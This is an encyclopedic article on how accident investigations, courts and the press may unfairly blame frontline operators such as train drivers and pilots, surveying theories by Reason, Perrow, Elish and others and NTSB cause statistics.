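# Scapegoating of frontline operators in accident investigations

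## What it means to make a scapegoat of an operator

Scapegoating a frontline operator means giving the person nearest to an accident more blame or punishment than their part in it warrants, while others who contributed get less than their share. An operator is someone who directly runs or monitors a system when it fails, such as a pilot, a nurse, a train driver, an air traffic controller, or the safety driver in a self-driving car under test. Managers, designers and regulators also shape accidents, usually from an office months or years earlier. Safety researchers have complained for decades that investigators focus too much on the operator and too little on everyone else. The complaint is plausible but hard to check, partly because "blame" covers several things that different institutions assign for different reasons.

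An invented case helps to distinguish them. At the end of a night shift, a train driver passes a red signal and hits the back of a standing train, killing a passenger. Other drivers had reported that the signal was hard to see, but the company that owns the track had done nothing. The driver's employer, a separate company, had lengthened the shift by two hours within the past year.

### The trigger and the conditions

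Nobody in this story disputes that the driver braked too late, and the passenger would be alive if the driver had braked in time. But the mistake would have been much less likely under the old roster, or if the signal had been in plain view.

The psychologist James Reason (1990) distinguished active failures from latent failures in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, and these terms are now standard. An active failure is an error or violation with an immediate bad effect, and Reason listed train drivers among the people who typically commit one. A latent failure is a decision whose harm lies dormant until an operator's act or a technical fault brings it out. Designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff are most likely to make such decisions. On this account, operators supply the local trigger for a disaster but are rarely its main instigators.

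Ten years later, in *Human error*, Reason (2000) wrote of latent conditions instead and described two ways they do damage. Some, like the longer roster, provoke errors in the workplace through fatigue, understaffing or time pressure. Others leave a lasting weakness in the defences, such as an alarm that nobody trusts or, in the invented case, a signal that drivers cannot easily see. Reason added that the decisions behind latent conditions may be mistaken but need not be. A roster can be lawful and carefully considered and still tire people out, so tracing an accident back to a manager's decision does not show that the manager did anything wrong.

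Reason also conceded in his earlier paper that the idea of latent failures would be of little use if investigators could recognise them only in retrospect. Every railway has some awkward signals and some tired drivers, and after a crash somebody will find one. In the invented case, the signal was recognisable as a problem before the crash because drivers had reported it, but the roster was recognisable only if somebody had worked out, or should have worked out, what the extra hours would do.

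The physician Richard Cook took a more radical view in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998). He argued that each contributor to an accident is necessary and only the combination is sufficient, so no investigator can isolate a single root cause. If he is right, we can't decide between the driver and the roster on causal grounds alone. Someone has to choose which contributor to stress, and the choice depends a good deal on the inquiry's purpose.

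### The inquiries that may follow

Up to five kinds of inquiry could follow the crash, several of them at once.

A safety investigation looks for causes to prevent the next accident. In Britain, the *Railways and Transport Safety Act 2003* requires the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) to try to find out what caused a serious accident and forbids it to consider or determine blame or liability. A similar US federal regulation, which FindLaw reprints as *Nature of investigation*, describes National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigations as fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties.

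The main reason for the bar is practical. Only the driver knows how the signal looked from the cab that morning and how hard it was to stay awake, and a driver who expects the answer to reach a prosecutor has every reason to keep quiet. The CPS, the prosecution service for England and Wales, accepts in its agreement with the accident branches that their work depends on witnesses talking openly and without delay. The *Memorandum of Understanding* that the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the rail regulator, signed with RAIB and the British Transport Police in January 2020 turns this into procedure. RAIB normally interviews people first, without the other two bodies present. The police may give their witness statements to RAIB, but RAIB may not hand over its own unless the witness consents or a court orders it. A RAIB leaflet for witnesses says that the employer does not get RAIB's statements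 either. The law protects the driver's account but not the facts in general, so RAIB can still tell the police what the train's data recorder shows about the braking.

Another reason is fairness, because a safety investigation has no defendant and no cross-examination. The American pilots' association AOPA, in *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation*, argues that if the NTSB's opinions on cause counted in court, the board would be acting as judge and jury without a full record. Congress has barred the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil action for damages, in a statute published by govinfo. CSH Law's *What information from an NTSB report is admissible evidence in court* describes *Davis v. Cessna*, in which an Arizona appeal court reversed a verdict because the jury had heard the board's conclusion of pilot error.

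The employer's internal inquiry is meant to correct the company's procedures and to decide whether to discipline anyone. Its weakness is that the managers who commission it may be the ones who approved the roster. In Human Factors 101's *Why address human factors in investigations?*, a former safety inspector recalls that many company reports simply gave "human error" as the cause and stopped. This is one person's recollection, but Britain's Health and Safety Executive also considered the habit common. Its 1999 guidance, quoted on the same page, called blaming the individual directly involved a "typical but short-sighted response".

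A criminal case determines whether a person or company committed an offence. After the invented crash, the police would consider manslaughter, while the regulator would look for breaches of health and safety law, which could implicate the employer or the track owner as easily as the driver. A civil suit determines who must compensate the family. This is usually a company, because English law generally makes employers pay for their employees' negligence at work, so the outcome is weak evidence of who behaved badly.

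Last, ministers may set up a public inquiry if the event causes wide concern. Under the *Inquiries Act 2005*, the panel has no power to determine anyone's civil or criminal liability. The government's explanatory notes to the Act concede that people often feel strongly that an inquiry should establish who is to blame, but they give its aim as restoring public confidence and preventing a recurrence.

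Both Acts allow investigators to publish their findings even where people are likely to infer liability from them, so Parliament plainly foresaw that readers would draw their own conclusions. Although RAIB had no power to convict the driver, a newspaper could treat a sentence it published as a conviction.

### Probable cause and contributing factor

An accident report is most likely to make a scapegoat of an operator in its statement of cause. American transport investigators name a probable cause, which comes first and gets most of the attention, and then contributing factors. In one minor accident on an airport apron, a tug driver pushing back an airliner struck the tail of another after missing a colleague's signal to stop. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said the probable cause was the two workers' lack of communication and the tug driver's failure to watch the colleague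 properly. It listed the nearby lightning, which was why the ground crew were not wearing headsets, as a contributing factor. It did not list the company, or its procedure for moving aircraft without headsets, in either category.

IFALPA's *Removal of "Causes" in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) quotes the definitions in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation. Causes are actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident. Contributing factors are those which, if absent, would have made the accident less likely or its consequences milder. Neither term implies fault. Under these definitions, the driver's failure to brake is both a cause and a contributing factor, and arguably so is the badly placed signal. The definitions do not reserve the word "cause" for what the operator did. From the same facts, one investigator could write that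 the driver's failure to stop caused the crash, with the signal and the roster contributing, and another could write that the track owner's neglect of the drivers' reports caused it.

IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, wants investigators to stop using the word "cause". It argues that journalists often read only the paragraph stating the cause, and that the public takes it as a verdict on whoever "caused" the accident. Pilots have an interest in making this argument, but investigators in several countries, including Australia, Brazil and New Zealand, have given up the word or never used it. Some train drivers have also taken the word as a verdict. *Drivers blamed for train crashes seek exoneration* (Clement, 2001) reported that two British drivers, from the collisions at Watford in 1996 and Southall in 1997, were demanding the withdrawal of official verdicts that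 made them the "primary cause". Annex 13 still uses the word, but its current edition, as summarised in IFALPA and IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), asks for deeper systemic causes or factors as well as the immediate ones.

### A test for scapegoating

Psychologists who study scapegoating define it in terms of excess. For Rothschild and colleagues, in *A dual-motive model of scapegoating* (2012), it means attributing "inordinate blame" for a bad outcome to a person or group. To use this on accidents one needs some idea of what an ordinate amount would be. Three things about the operator bear on it:

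- **Control.** Could the driver have prevented the crash, given how late the signal came into view and how tired the driver was? Could the driver have refused the shift without losing pay or the job?
- **Knowledge.** Had anyone passed on the other drivers' reports? The test is what the driver knew at the time, which is difficult to apply fairly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once one knows it.
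- **Conduct.** Was this a lapse that a competent driver might make, or was the driver reading a phone? Just culture, the policy of sparing honest mistakes while still punishing recklessness, turns mainly on this point.

An operator is a scapegoat when the blame exceeds what their control, knowledge and conduct warrant and other contributors get off lightly. Both conditions are necessary. If a court jails a driver for an honest lapse and punishes the managers just as harshly, it has been too harsh on all of them but has not made a scapegoat of anyone. If the driver was on the phone and receives a fitting punishment while the managers escape, the managers have been treated wrongly, but the driver has no special grievance.

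An operator can therefore be at fault and still be a scapegoat. RAIB's *Report 18/2016* (2016) deals with two freight drivers who passed red signals near Reading after briefly falling asleep towards the end of long night shifts. They had slept too little beforehand, partly because the rest facilities at their depot were not fit for purpose. Neither had reported being unfit for duty, which RAIB also treated as causal. The drivers had done something wrong, but anyone who held them solely responsible for the incidents would be blaming them too much.

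The test is weakest at the word "warrant", because no scale converts a degree of control into months in prison, and reasonable people will disagree. Comparing cases helps. Suppose another driver, equally tired, had passed the same signal a month earlier with an empty line ahead, and had been given a day's retraining. If the driver in the fatal crash goes to prison, the difference can't be explained by control, knowledge or conduct. This still doesn't prove scapegoating, since many legal systems deliberately punish more when someone dies. It is often better to compare the driver with the people who received the reports about the signal, who had more time to think and more power to act, and whose inaction contributed to the same death.

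### Finding, blame, sanction and remedy

Evidence about who "gets the blame" may concern any of four things, and in the invented case each could land on somebody different.

| What is at issue | Who decides | One possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Causal finding | Safety investigators | The driver's failure to stop is the probable cause; the signal and the roster are contributing factors |
| Public blame | Press, passengers, colleagues | The employer's chief executive, once the longer roster comes to light |
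| Sanction | Courts, employers, licensing bodies | A fine for the employer; the driver keeps the job |
| Remedy | Whoever can change the system | The track owner moves the signal |

The driver might equally have gone to prison while the chief executive stayed out of the news, even with the same causal finding. A count of probable causes therefore does not show who suffers for accidents, and a low number of prosecutions does not mean that the public thinks well of operators.

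Real cases can be analysed in the same way. In July 2022 a freight train passed a red signal near Doncaster at 48 mph and hit the back of a stationary one. The signal had been in view for about nine seconds, two more than the standard requires. RAIB's *Collision between two freight trains at Loversall Carr Junction, Doncaster* (2023) lists as the first causal factor that the driver did not control the train's speed, having lost awareness of the task, probably through fatigue. RAIB (2025) told a seminar for investigators that the driver had been awake for more than 21 hours.

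RAIB began its findings with the driver and placed the employer, GB Railfreight, lower down among the "underlying factors", its term for causes that lie in management or organisation. GB Railfreight had moved the driver's base, which lengthened the journey to work from six minutes to nearly an hour, and then left travelling time out of its fatigue calculation. The driver's score that night was 19.38, and the company looked more closely only at scores of 45 or above. Three months earlier, the driver had braked hard for a red signal and told an assessor that tiredness might be the reason, but nobody followed it up. RAIB addressed its two recommendations to GB Railfreight and the industry's standards body, and gave drivers only a reminder of what flashing yellow signals mean.

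Sanctions against an operator can change even when the basic facts of the accident do not. In March 1989 a train passed a red signal near Purley, south of London, and hit another train, killing five people. The driver, Robert Morgan, had 23 years' experience and what The Independent called an exemplary record. He pleaded guilty to two counts of manslaughter and received 18 months, 12 of them suspended, which an appeal cut to four months. Some 18 years after the crash, as Railnews (2008) reported, three judges ruled the convictions unsafe in light of new evidence about the signal, though Morgan's train had still passed it at red.

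## Theories of why blame falls on operators

When a train passes a red signal, the inquiry understandably starts with the driver. Theories of blame try to explain why it might also end there. Reason noted in a 1990 paper that front-line errors often feature prominently in accident investigations, but he argued in the same paper that operators are not usually the main instigators. If he was right on both points, investigators focus on operators for some reason other than their causal importance.

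To explain why blame falls on operators, psychologists have looked at how people judge one another, and sociologists at what organizations stand to gain. Most of them base their arguments on a few famous accidents. A loosely stated theory will fit almost any accident after the fact, so it helps to ask what evidence would count against each theory.

### Blame as a habit of mind

Blaming operators is older than modern industry. Woods and Cook recount in *Perspectives on Human Error* that the astronomer Maskelyne dismissed his assistant Kinnebrook in 1796 because Kinnebrook's observations did not match his own. Another astronomer, Bessel, later studied the case and found systematic factors that made such observations imprecise, so Maskelyne had blamed Kinnebrook for a general problem with observing.

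The best-known psychological account of why operators are blamed is the blame cycle, which Reason described in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). It starts from the ordinary belief that people choose what they do. If a driver could have stopped and didn't, the failure looks at least partly deliberate, so managers reprimand the driver. But nobody chooses to lose concentration, so the reprimand does little to prevent the next lapse. When the driver lapses again, managers believe the driver ignored a warning and impose a harsher penalty. A railway could repeat this cycle several times without anyone moving a badly placed signal or shortening a roster.

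The cycle depends on the claim that reprimands do little. This claim is convincing for slips and lapses, which nobody intends, but much less so for a driver who reads a phone at the controls, because the fear of dismissal may well change that choice. The theory would be weakened if companies that disciplined people more, with the same hours and equipment, had fewer honest lapses. The test would have to count lapses without relying on staff reports, because people who expect punishment have a reason to hide them.

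In "Engineering a Safety Culture", a later chapter of the book, Reason added an organizational motive. Some organizations find a way to calm their collective anxiety and repeat it whether or not it improves safety, because the relief is rewarding. Writing another procedure, or blaming and retraining the person involved, may leave the system as dangerous as before, but managers can at least show that they have done something. Blaming frontline workers also deflects blame from the organization. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker similarly argues in *Punishing People or Learning from Failure* that punishment preserves the belief that the system is basically safe, because it treats the culprit as a unique part of the failure.

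People may blame operators to relieve their own anxiety or to deflect blame from themselves, and a manager may well have both motives. Passengers have no blame to deflect, but an unexplained crash may frighten them more than it frightens the company's managers. If people blame operators mainly to relieve anxiety, passengers should do it as readily as managers, but if deflection matters more, managers should be much keener to do it than anyone else.

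### Who gains from a verdict of operator error

Cook and Woods (1994) observe in *Operating at the Sharp End* that "human error" generally refers to mistakes by people at the "sharp end", Reason's name for those who deal directly with the hazardous process, such as pilots. The phrase could also cover a designer's mistake. Designers and managers work at the "blunt end", where they set the constraints and supply the resources.

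The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Organizational Context of Human Factors* (1982), a report for the US Office of Naval Research, that people arrive at a verdict of operator error in one of two ways. It can be a residual category, which people use when no equipment broke and they conclude that the operator must have been at fault. The verdict can also be political, serving the interests of people who favour a sophisticated design. Because they believe such a design is less prone to failure than a simple one, they have to find the fault in whoever was running it.

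Perrow attributed the politics of blame to who bears the consequences of bad design. An engineer who puts a safety device almost out of reach will probably never learn what happened as a result. Top managers may hear little about the problem, perhaps only after they have awarded the next contract. The operators know, but everyone else regards their complaints as self-serving. At Boeing, Perrow heard about a radio receiver for the new 767 whose knobs were very hard to turn. The designers rejected a human factors engineer's opinion that the knobs were too stiff, as well as a test in which only the stronger half of men and the strongest quarter of women could turn them. They gave way after the engineer measured the knobs on three older Boeing aircraft and formally presented the figures. If the receiver had gone into service unchanged, any mistake in setting it would have counted as pilot error.

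Perrow (1999), in *Normal accidents* (first published in 1984), argued that blaming operators can be unfair as well as convenient. In some systems, small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw, which Perrow called interactive complexity. If the system is also tightly coupled, the effects spread too fast for anyone to isolate them. The operators cannot understand what is happening for a critical period, and people can say only afterwards that the operators "should have zigged instead of zagged". Perrow also compared the consequences of the possible verdicts. A finding of faulty design means shutting plants and refitting them, and a finding of bad management threatens the people in charge. A finding of operator error lets the system carry on much as before, with some extra training.

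If interests shape who gets blamed, blame should vary with operators' power, and Perrow drew that conclusion in the 1982 report. He saw significant resistance to findings of operator error only where operators were strong and well organized. The American airline pilots' union had the money to investigate every accident labelled "pilot error", while operators in nuclear and chemical plants had low pay, little formal training and low status. The theory would be much weaker if investigators blamed pilots and plant operators equally often for comparable accidents.

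Perrow called most of his account of how organizations influence designers conjecture, and knew of no systematic studies or even good case studies. He also complained that the NTSB and many congressional inquiries seemed to prefer the charge of operator error. This fits poorly with his own theory, because neither has to pay for a refit. He thought that blaming operators wards off the worse thought that if engineers cannot make some systems safe, nobody should build them. This explanation is much closer to Reason's, which is based on anxiety, than to one based on material interest.

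Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reject Perrow's pessimism. They argue that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which adds complexity because it requires backups. Designers can often remove the hazard instead, or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. Managers and designers are as innocent as the operator if an accident was unavoidable, but whoever chose a complicated design bears some responsibility if a simpler one would have prevented the accident.

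Richard Cook and Christopher Nemeth applied the argument from interests to individual organizations in a 2010 article, *"Those found responsible have been sacked"*. They argued that a finding of error is useful to an organization whether or not it is accurate. It limits liability, because the institution is less implicated when the fault belongs to one employee. It preserves a sense of control, because a hospital knows how to dismiss a nurse but may not know how to fix its system for dispensing drugs. It also reassures the other nurses, who can tell themselves that they would never have made that mistake.

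Blaming a nurse won't protect an English hospital from a claim for damages, because employers in England are usually liable for their staff's negligence. It could still help if a prosecutor is considering charges against the hospital or its managers. If organizations blame operators to protect themselves, they should do so soonest when they have most to fear from a wider inquiry. If employers with little at stake dismissed people just as quickly, anger would be a better explanation.

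### What blame does to reform

The sociologists Thomas Drabek and Enrico Quarantelli were more interested in the effects of blaming individuals than in its causes. Their 1967 article *Scapegoats, Villains, and Disasters* drew on the 1963 Indianapolis Coliseum explosion, in which leaking propane killed more than 70 people at an ice show. A grand jury indicted fire officials and managers from the gas supplier and the arena. Drabek and Quarantelli argued that pursuing individuals delays or prevents structural change, because it draws attention away from the conditions behind a disaster and gives the public the impression that someone is already fixing the problem.

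This theory concerns whether people or structures are blamed. It is not strictly about operators, since most of the accused in Indianapolis were managers and officials, and jailing an executive could delay reform as much as jailing a driver. A trial might instead speed reform, because it can keep an accident in the news for years and make internal documents public. One test would be whether reform came more slowly after accidents that led to prosecutions than after similar ones that did not. The comparison is difficult because the worst disasters tend to produce both prosecutions and reform.

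The British railways may offer an example of such a delay. Before the Ladbroke Grove collision of 1999, a driver passed a signal at red. According to Thompsons' *Human error who is to blame*, an article by a trade-union law firm, trains had passed that signal at red eight times in the previous six years, and each time the explanation was "driver error". Eight similar errors at one signal are a good reason to examine the signal, but people have no reason to count the errors if each one already seems fully explained.

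In a 2008 literature review, the Italian sociologist Maurizio Catino named the two ways of thinking "individual blame logic" and "organizational function logic". People using individual blame logic ask who made the mistake and what they deserve for it. This is typical of criminal law, where prosecutors have to prove a charge against a particular defendant. People using organizational function logic ask what made the mistake likely and how to remove that cause. *Between an accusatory paradigm, based on individual blame, and an organizational, functional approach* uses the same contrast to predict that if an organization punishes or removes the person without examining the system, other people will repeat the error.

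Catino's contrast doesn't assume bad faith, since a prosecutor who convicts a driver and ignores the roster may be doing exactly what the law requires. It also implies that findings depend largely on the type of investigation, so the same crash should produce a culprit in court and a list of conditions in a safety report. If safety reports focused on operators as much as prosecutors do, that would count against this explanation and suggest that the habit of blaming individuals has causes beyond legal procedure.

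### Officials, leaders and blame that moves upward

In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood observes that the public punishes officials for failures more than it rewards them for successes, so officials put a good deal of effort into avoiding blame. They can make excuses or change the subject. They can delegate risky work beforehand, so that somebody else is responsible when it goes wrong. They can also choose policies that leave them little to answer for, such as following a fixed protocol instead of using their own judgement.

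On a railway, Hood's theory would have a minister leave safety to the train company, and the company write a rule for every hazard it can think of. A driver who breaks one of the rules then takes the blame, even if nobody could keep to the timetable while obeying them all. But a driver who followed the rules has a good defence, and the blame would probably go back up to whoever wrote them. The theory predicts that blame will settle on the last person to hold formal responsibility, who will often be an operator but could equally be a contractor or the head of an agency.

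Others have suggested that blame tends to fall on people higher up. According to *Blame Assignment in a Diffuse Disaster Situation* (1982), a number of disaster studies in the 1950s looked at blame and scapegoating before researchers lost interest in the subject. Rue Bucher published one of them in 1957, based on interviews after three airliner crashes in the Newark area of New Jersey. Interviewees who blamed anyone tended to pass over those immediately involved and blame people higher up, who they thought could prevent another crash but would not do so unless pushed. When the purpose of blame is to prevent another crash, it makes sense to direct it at someone with the power to change things.

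Leaders may also attract blame because they are easy to see. In a 1964 paper on baseball, William Gamson and Norman Scotch argued that a losing club cannot replace its whole team, so it dismisses the manager as a ritual that makes little difference to results. A transport minister or chief executive is in a similar position after a disaster. Dismissing someone the public recognizes looks more contrite than dismissing an unknown signaller. Both arguments predict that blame will move up the hierarchy as an accident becomes more public. They would be wrong if the most heavily reported disasters left the leaders in place and the operators disgraced.

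### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued that the operator of a highly automated system can take the moral and legal blame when the system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish thought this shift of blame could happen by accident as well as by intention.

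She based the idea mainly on two cases, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. For each, she compared what the operators could know and do with what the American press reported. The news stories led with the operators' mistakes and mentioned problems such as a poorly designed control room, or sensors already due for replacement, only much further down. She then applied the idea to self-driving cars, including the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

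The aviation case suggests how rules could produce a crumple zone that nobody planned. Under the certification standards that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. US regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. If the autopilot hands over as designed and the crew then loses control, the pilot is the only component that can have malfunctioned. Yet research on human performance has found that people cope badly with sudden handovers and lose skill when a machine does most of the flying.

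Blame can also fall on people who do not work with the machine. In its public record of its self-driving tests between 2015 and 2017, Google attributed nearly all the collisions to human drivers. Many of these drivers had rear-ended a Google car, and Elish suggested that the cars may have been driving in a way other people did not expect.

Elish also offered a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerized radiotherapy machine that delivered massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. Elish pointed to several differences from her main cases. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. The machine had also not worked as its designers intended, whereas the automation in her main cases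 broadly had. A moral crumple zone should therefore be most likely when the news breaks at once, the operator could see that something was wrong, and the automation worked as designed.

Evidence can contradict these conditions more easily than the rest of the theory, although a single counterexample can't show which of the differences mattered. The main cases don't test the theory, because Elish chose famous accidents in which the press had focused on the operators. They show that blame can fall on people with limited control and suggest how, but they can't show how often this happens or whether operators of automated systems fare worse than operators of manual ones. That would require collecting accidents of both kinds without regard to who was blamed. Elish also confined her argument to cultural perceptions, particularly in the United States, and set aside theories of legal liability. Her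 evidence is about public blame and is of little use for determining who goes to prison or loses a licence.

### The case for holding individuals to account

All these theories explain blame by something other than what the operator did, but people sometimes blame an operator because the operator behaved badly. Although Reason emphasized latent conditions, he accepted this in *Engineering a Safety Culture*. A small proportion of unsafe acts involve drugs, recklessness or sabotage, and he considered a "no-blame" culture neither feasible nor desirable. A blanket amnesty would lose the respect of the workforce, including those who work alongside reckless colleagues.

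Lord Denning went much further in *Alidair v. Taylor* (1978), which Reason quotes, holding that some jobs require so much skill and carry such danger that a single failure to meet the standard justifies dismissal. Reason replied that everyone makes mistakes, so airlines that followed this rule would eventually dismiss all their pilots. A milder version of Denning's view survives this objection: people who take a job in which other people's lives depend on them, and who receive the training and status that go with it, accept a stricter standard of care than the rest of us.

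Another reason given for blaming operators is deterrence. In 1996 oxygen generators caught fire in the hold of ValuJet Flight 592 and the aircraft crashed, killing 110 people. Maintenance workers had sent the generators off without their safety caps, and prosecutors charged some of them. The editor of *Aviation Week*, whom Dekker quotes, thought the charges were right because people who do a job badly should have some fear of prosecution. Dekker answered that no caps were available in Miami, and that the work card required hurried mechanics, many of them Spanish speakers, to distinguish "expired" canisters from "expended" ones. His answer defends these mechanics well, but it doesn't refute the general argument for deterrence.

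Dekker's general claim that punishing and learning are mutually exclusive goes too far. NASA's confidential reporting scheme for aviation offers no immunity for crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, but Reason reports that it grew from about 400 reports a month at first to more than 2,000 by the mid-1990s. Pilots were evidently willing to report lesser errors even though they could be punished for the worst conduct. In some settings, people also do wrong on purpose because they benefit from it. *From comments on accountability sinks*, a forum post that defends blamelessness in air traffic control, makes an exception for settings where the incentive to cheat is huge, such as government procurement.

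The bereaved also have a claim to an explanation from somebody who admits a part in what happened, which a system cannot give. Elish grants that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since nothing else can answer to society in a way that serves justice. She also cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum on the "problem of many hands". So many programmers and executives had a part in the Therac-25 that it became hard to see the responsibility of the few who mattered most.

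The greatest danger in tracing causes ever further back is that nobody in particular is left with anything to answer for. An investigation might trace a driver's tiredness to a roster, the roster to a budget, and the budget to a government that wanted cheaper trains. At each step more people have contributed, and each of them has contributed less. Reason came to share some of this worry. In a 1999 essay he asked whether investigators were searching too widely, and suggested that attention might have shifted too far towards causes remote in time and place. Such causes are often beyond any manager's control. They are also present in many organizations that have no accident, so they do little to explain why a particular organization had one. Dekker objects instead that investigators who look higher in the hierarchy may judge the supervisor with the same hindsight that they once applied to the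 pilot.

These are good arguments for holding people to account, but they don't apply only to operators. Deterrence may work better on a manager who ignores complaints about a signal than on a driver who is falling asleep. If justified accountability drives blame, we would expect penalties to depend on control, knowledge and conduct at every rank, and to be light for honest lapses however many people died.

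### Where the predictions conflict

- **Power.** If Perrow is right, operators with strong unions and high status should escape blame more often than others in comparable accidents. Reason's blame cycle gives no reason to expect a difference.
- **Forum.** Catino's contrast implies that courts will name a person and safety investigators will name conditions. Perrow expected official investigators to favour operator error too.
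- **Publicity.** Elish expects operators to take the blame when an accident makes news at once. Bucher's study and the baseball argument suggest that in the most public disasters it will rise to the leadership.
- **Automation.** On Elish's theory, blame stays with the operator as control passes to the machine. If people assign blame fairly, it should shrink along with the operator's control.
- **Aftermath.** Drabek and Quarantelli expect the pursuit of individuals to delay reform. Supporters of deterrence expect it to make the people who remain more careful.

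## What official accident reports name as causes

Perrow expected official investigators to favour operator error, and one way to test this is to count the causes they name. *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents* (2005), by Holloway of NASA and Johnson of the University of Glasgow, counts the causes named in all 114 major accident reports that the NTSB adopted from 1996 to 2004. Holloway and Johnson were responding to a complaint they had often heard at safety conferences, even from keynote speakers, that investigators stop as soon as they find somebody to blame.

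### Causes in 114 American reports

The two analysts worked separately. Each broke the NTSB's formal statement of cause in every report into single causes and sorted these into categories. One report covered a 2002 motorcoach crash near Victor, New York. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver falling asleep after deliberately not resting enough while off duty. It also listed contributing factors: a second driver did nothing to keep the exhausted one from driving, the bus company and its holding company did not oversee their drivers adequately, and the passengers had no restraints. One analyst counted five causes in this statement: two involving individuals, two involving organizations and one involving design.

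In the final tally, "individuals" covered operators' errors and poor maintenance, and "organizations" covered companies and regulators. The remaining causes were equipment and its design, the weather, or factors the NTSB could not determine. The ranges in the table show where the two analysts differed.

| Type of accident | Reports | Individuals' share of causes | Organizations' share of causes | Reports naming individuals but no organization | Reports naming organizations but no individual |
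|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 30 | 42–43% | 44–47% | 9 | 7–8 |
| Rail | 28 | 30–36% | 48–54% | 3–5 | 7–9 |
| Highway | 21 | 31–36% | 42–44% | 0 | 3–4 |
| Marine | 16 | 24–29% | 51–54% | 2–3 | 6–7 |
| Pipeline | 11 | 9–21% | 68–71% | 0 | 5–8 |
| Hazardous materials | 8 | 14% | 67–71% | 0 | 4–5 |
| All | 114 | 31–32% | 49–50% | 15–16 | 33–40 |

Holloway and Johnson concluded that the usual complaint, that the NTSB blames most accidents on human error and its investigators stop at the first culprit, is false for these reports. Individuals accounted for fewer of the causes than organizations did. Only 13 or 14% of the reports named individuals and no organization, while more than twice as many named organizations and no individual. Holloway and Johnson reached this conclusion even though they put doubtful cases under human error and counted bad maintenance as an individual's failing,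 when a company may well be behind it.

People who complain that operators are scapegoated often say that human error causes 75 to 80% of accidents. In the reports on 21 highway crashes, human error made up only about a third of all causes, but 67 to 71% of the reports named at least one human error, which is closer to the usual claim. People can therefore support or dispute the complaint by choosing which figure to quote.

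Aviation accounted for about a quarter of the reports but nine of the 15 or 16 that named individuals and no organization. Perrow expected the pilots' strong union to protect them from such findings. Yet the NTSB never named an individual alone after a highway crash, even though bus and truck drivers presumably have less power than pilots. These results don't support Perrow's theory, but they aren't a fair test of it, because the accidents were not alike and some of the individuals were mechanics.

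### Which causes come first

The NTSB ranks the sleeping driver as the probable cause and the missing restraints as a contributing factor, but a plain count gives them equal weight. Holloway and Johnson published separate figures for probable causes and contributing factors in the highway reports. They did the same for 22 NTSB shipping reports in a later paper, *A Longitudinal Analysis of the Causal Factors in Major Maritime Accidents*. The percentages for companies and regulators below come from adding two of their categories.

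| | Human error | Companies and regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, probable causes | 43–45% | 34–39% |
| Highway, contributing factors | 17–22% | 48–51% |
| Shipping, probable causes | 24–28% | 49–50% |
| Shipping, contributing factors | 17–22% | 47–51% |

In highway reports, human error makes up about twice as large a share of the probable causes as of the contributing factors. Of the 21 reports, 13 or 14 listed human error among the probable causes, and only six to eight listed a company. Someone who reads only the probable cause of a highway accident will therefore usually find a driver named. The NTSB's report on the Tempe crash, for example, ranked the safety driver's inattention above Uber's failings. In shipping reports, probable causes and contributing factors differ only slightly, and companies and regulators are the most common in both. The samples are small, but they suggest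 that the NTSB puts operators first in some kinds of accident, not as a general rule.

Investigators also choose how to rank causes. After a string of barges hit a bridge in St Louis, the NTSB gave the probable cause as both the captain's poor decision to attempt the passage at night in a flood and the company's failure to give adequate policy and direction for running its towboats safely. It could have ranked either one lower without changing the facts. Sometimes the board's members disagree. Holloway and Johnson's 2006 paper *Why System Safety Professionals Should Read Accident Reports* describes a school bus that ran off a bridge in Omaha in 2001. So many things had gone wrong, including narrow lanes, a lane shift for roadworks and a damaged railing, that the board could not agree unanimously on the probable cause.

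Naming an organizational cause does not always soften the verdict on the operator. The organizational cause in the Victor crash was the bus companies' failure to oversee their drivers, which implies that the drivers needed watching. A finding that the companies' rosters had made rest impossible would also have counted as one organizational cause, but it would have implied something very different about the driver.

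Investigators can be as lazy in naming organizational causes as in blaming operators. In *Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?*, Strauch (2015) quotes a journal editorial's complaint that investigators find it convenient to sum up their findings by declaring that a company had an inadequate safety culture. Strauch, who worked for the NTSB, thought that investigators should instead identify particular errors by the company and explain how each one contributed to the accident. Holloway and Johnson did not apply this standard in their count, which accepted every cause the NTSB named.

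### Canada and Scandinavia

Holloway and Johnson limited their claims to the reports they had studied, and their work on Canada supports that caution. In 27 investigations by Canada's Transportation Safety Board, individuals accounted for 50% of the causes and contributing factors in aviation and organizations for 22%. In the American aviation reports they had counted by the same method, individuals accounted for 37% and organizations for 48%.

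Johnson and Holloway then reviewed 160 Canadian shipping reports and again attributed about half of the causes to individuals, with 12 to 15% attributed to organizations. The figure for individuals is somewhat uncertain because their detailed table gives only 41 to 43% for human error alone. The half must include something else, perhaps maintenance or day-to-day operations. Even the lower figure is well above the American one.

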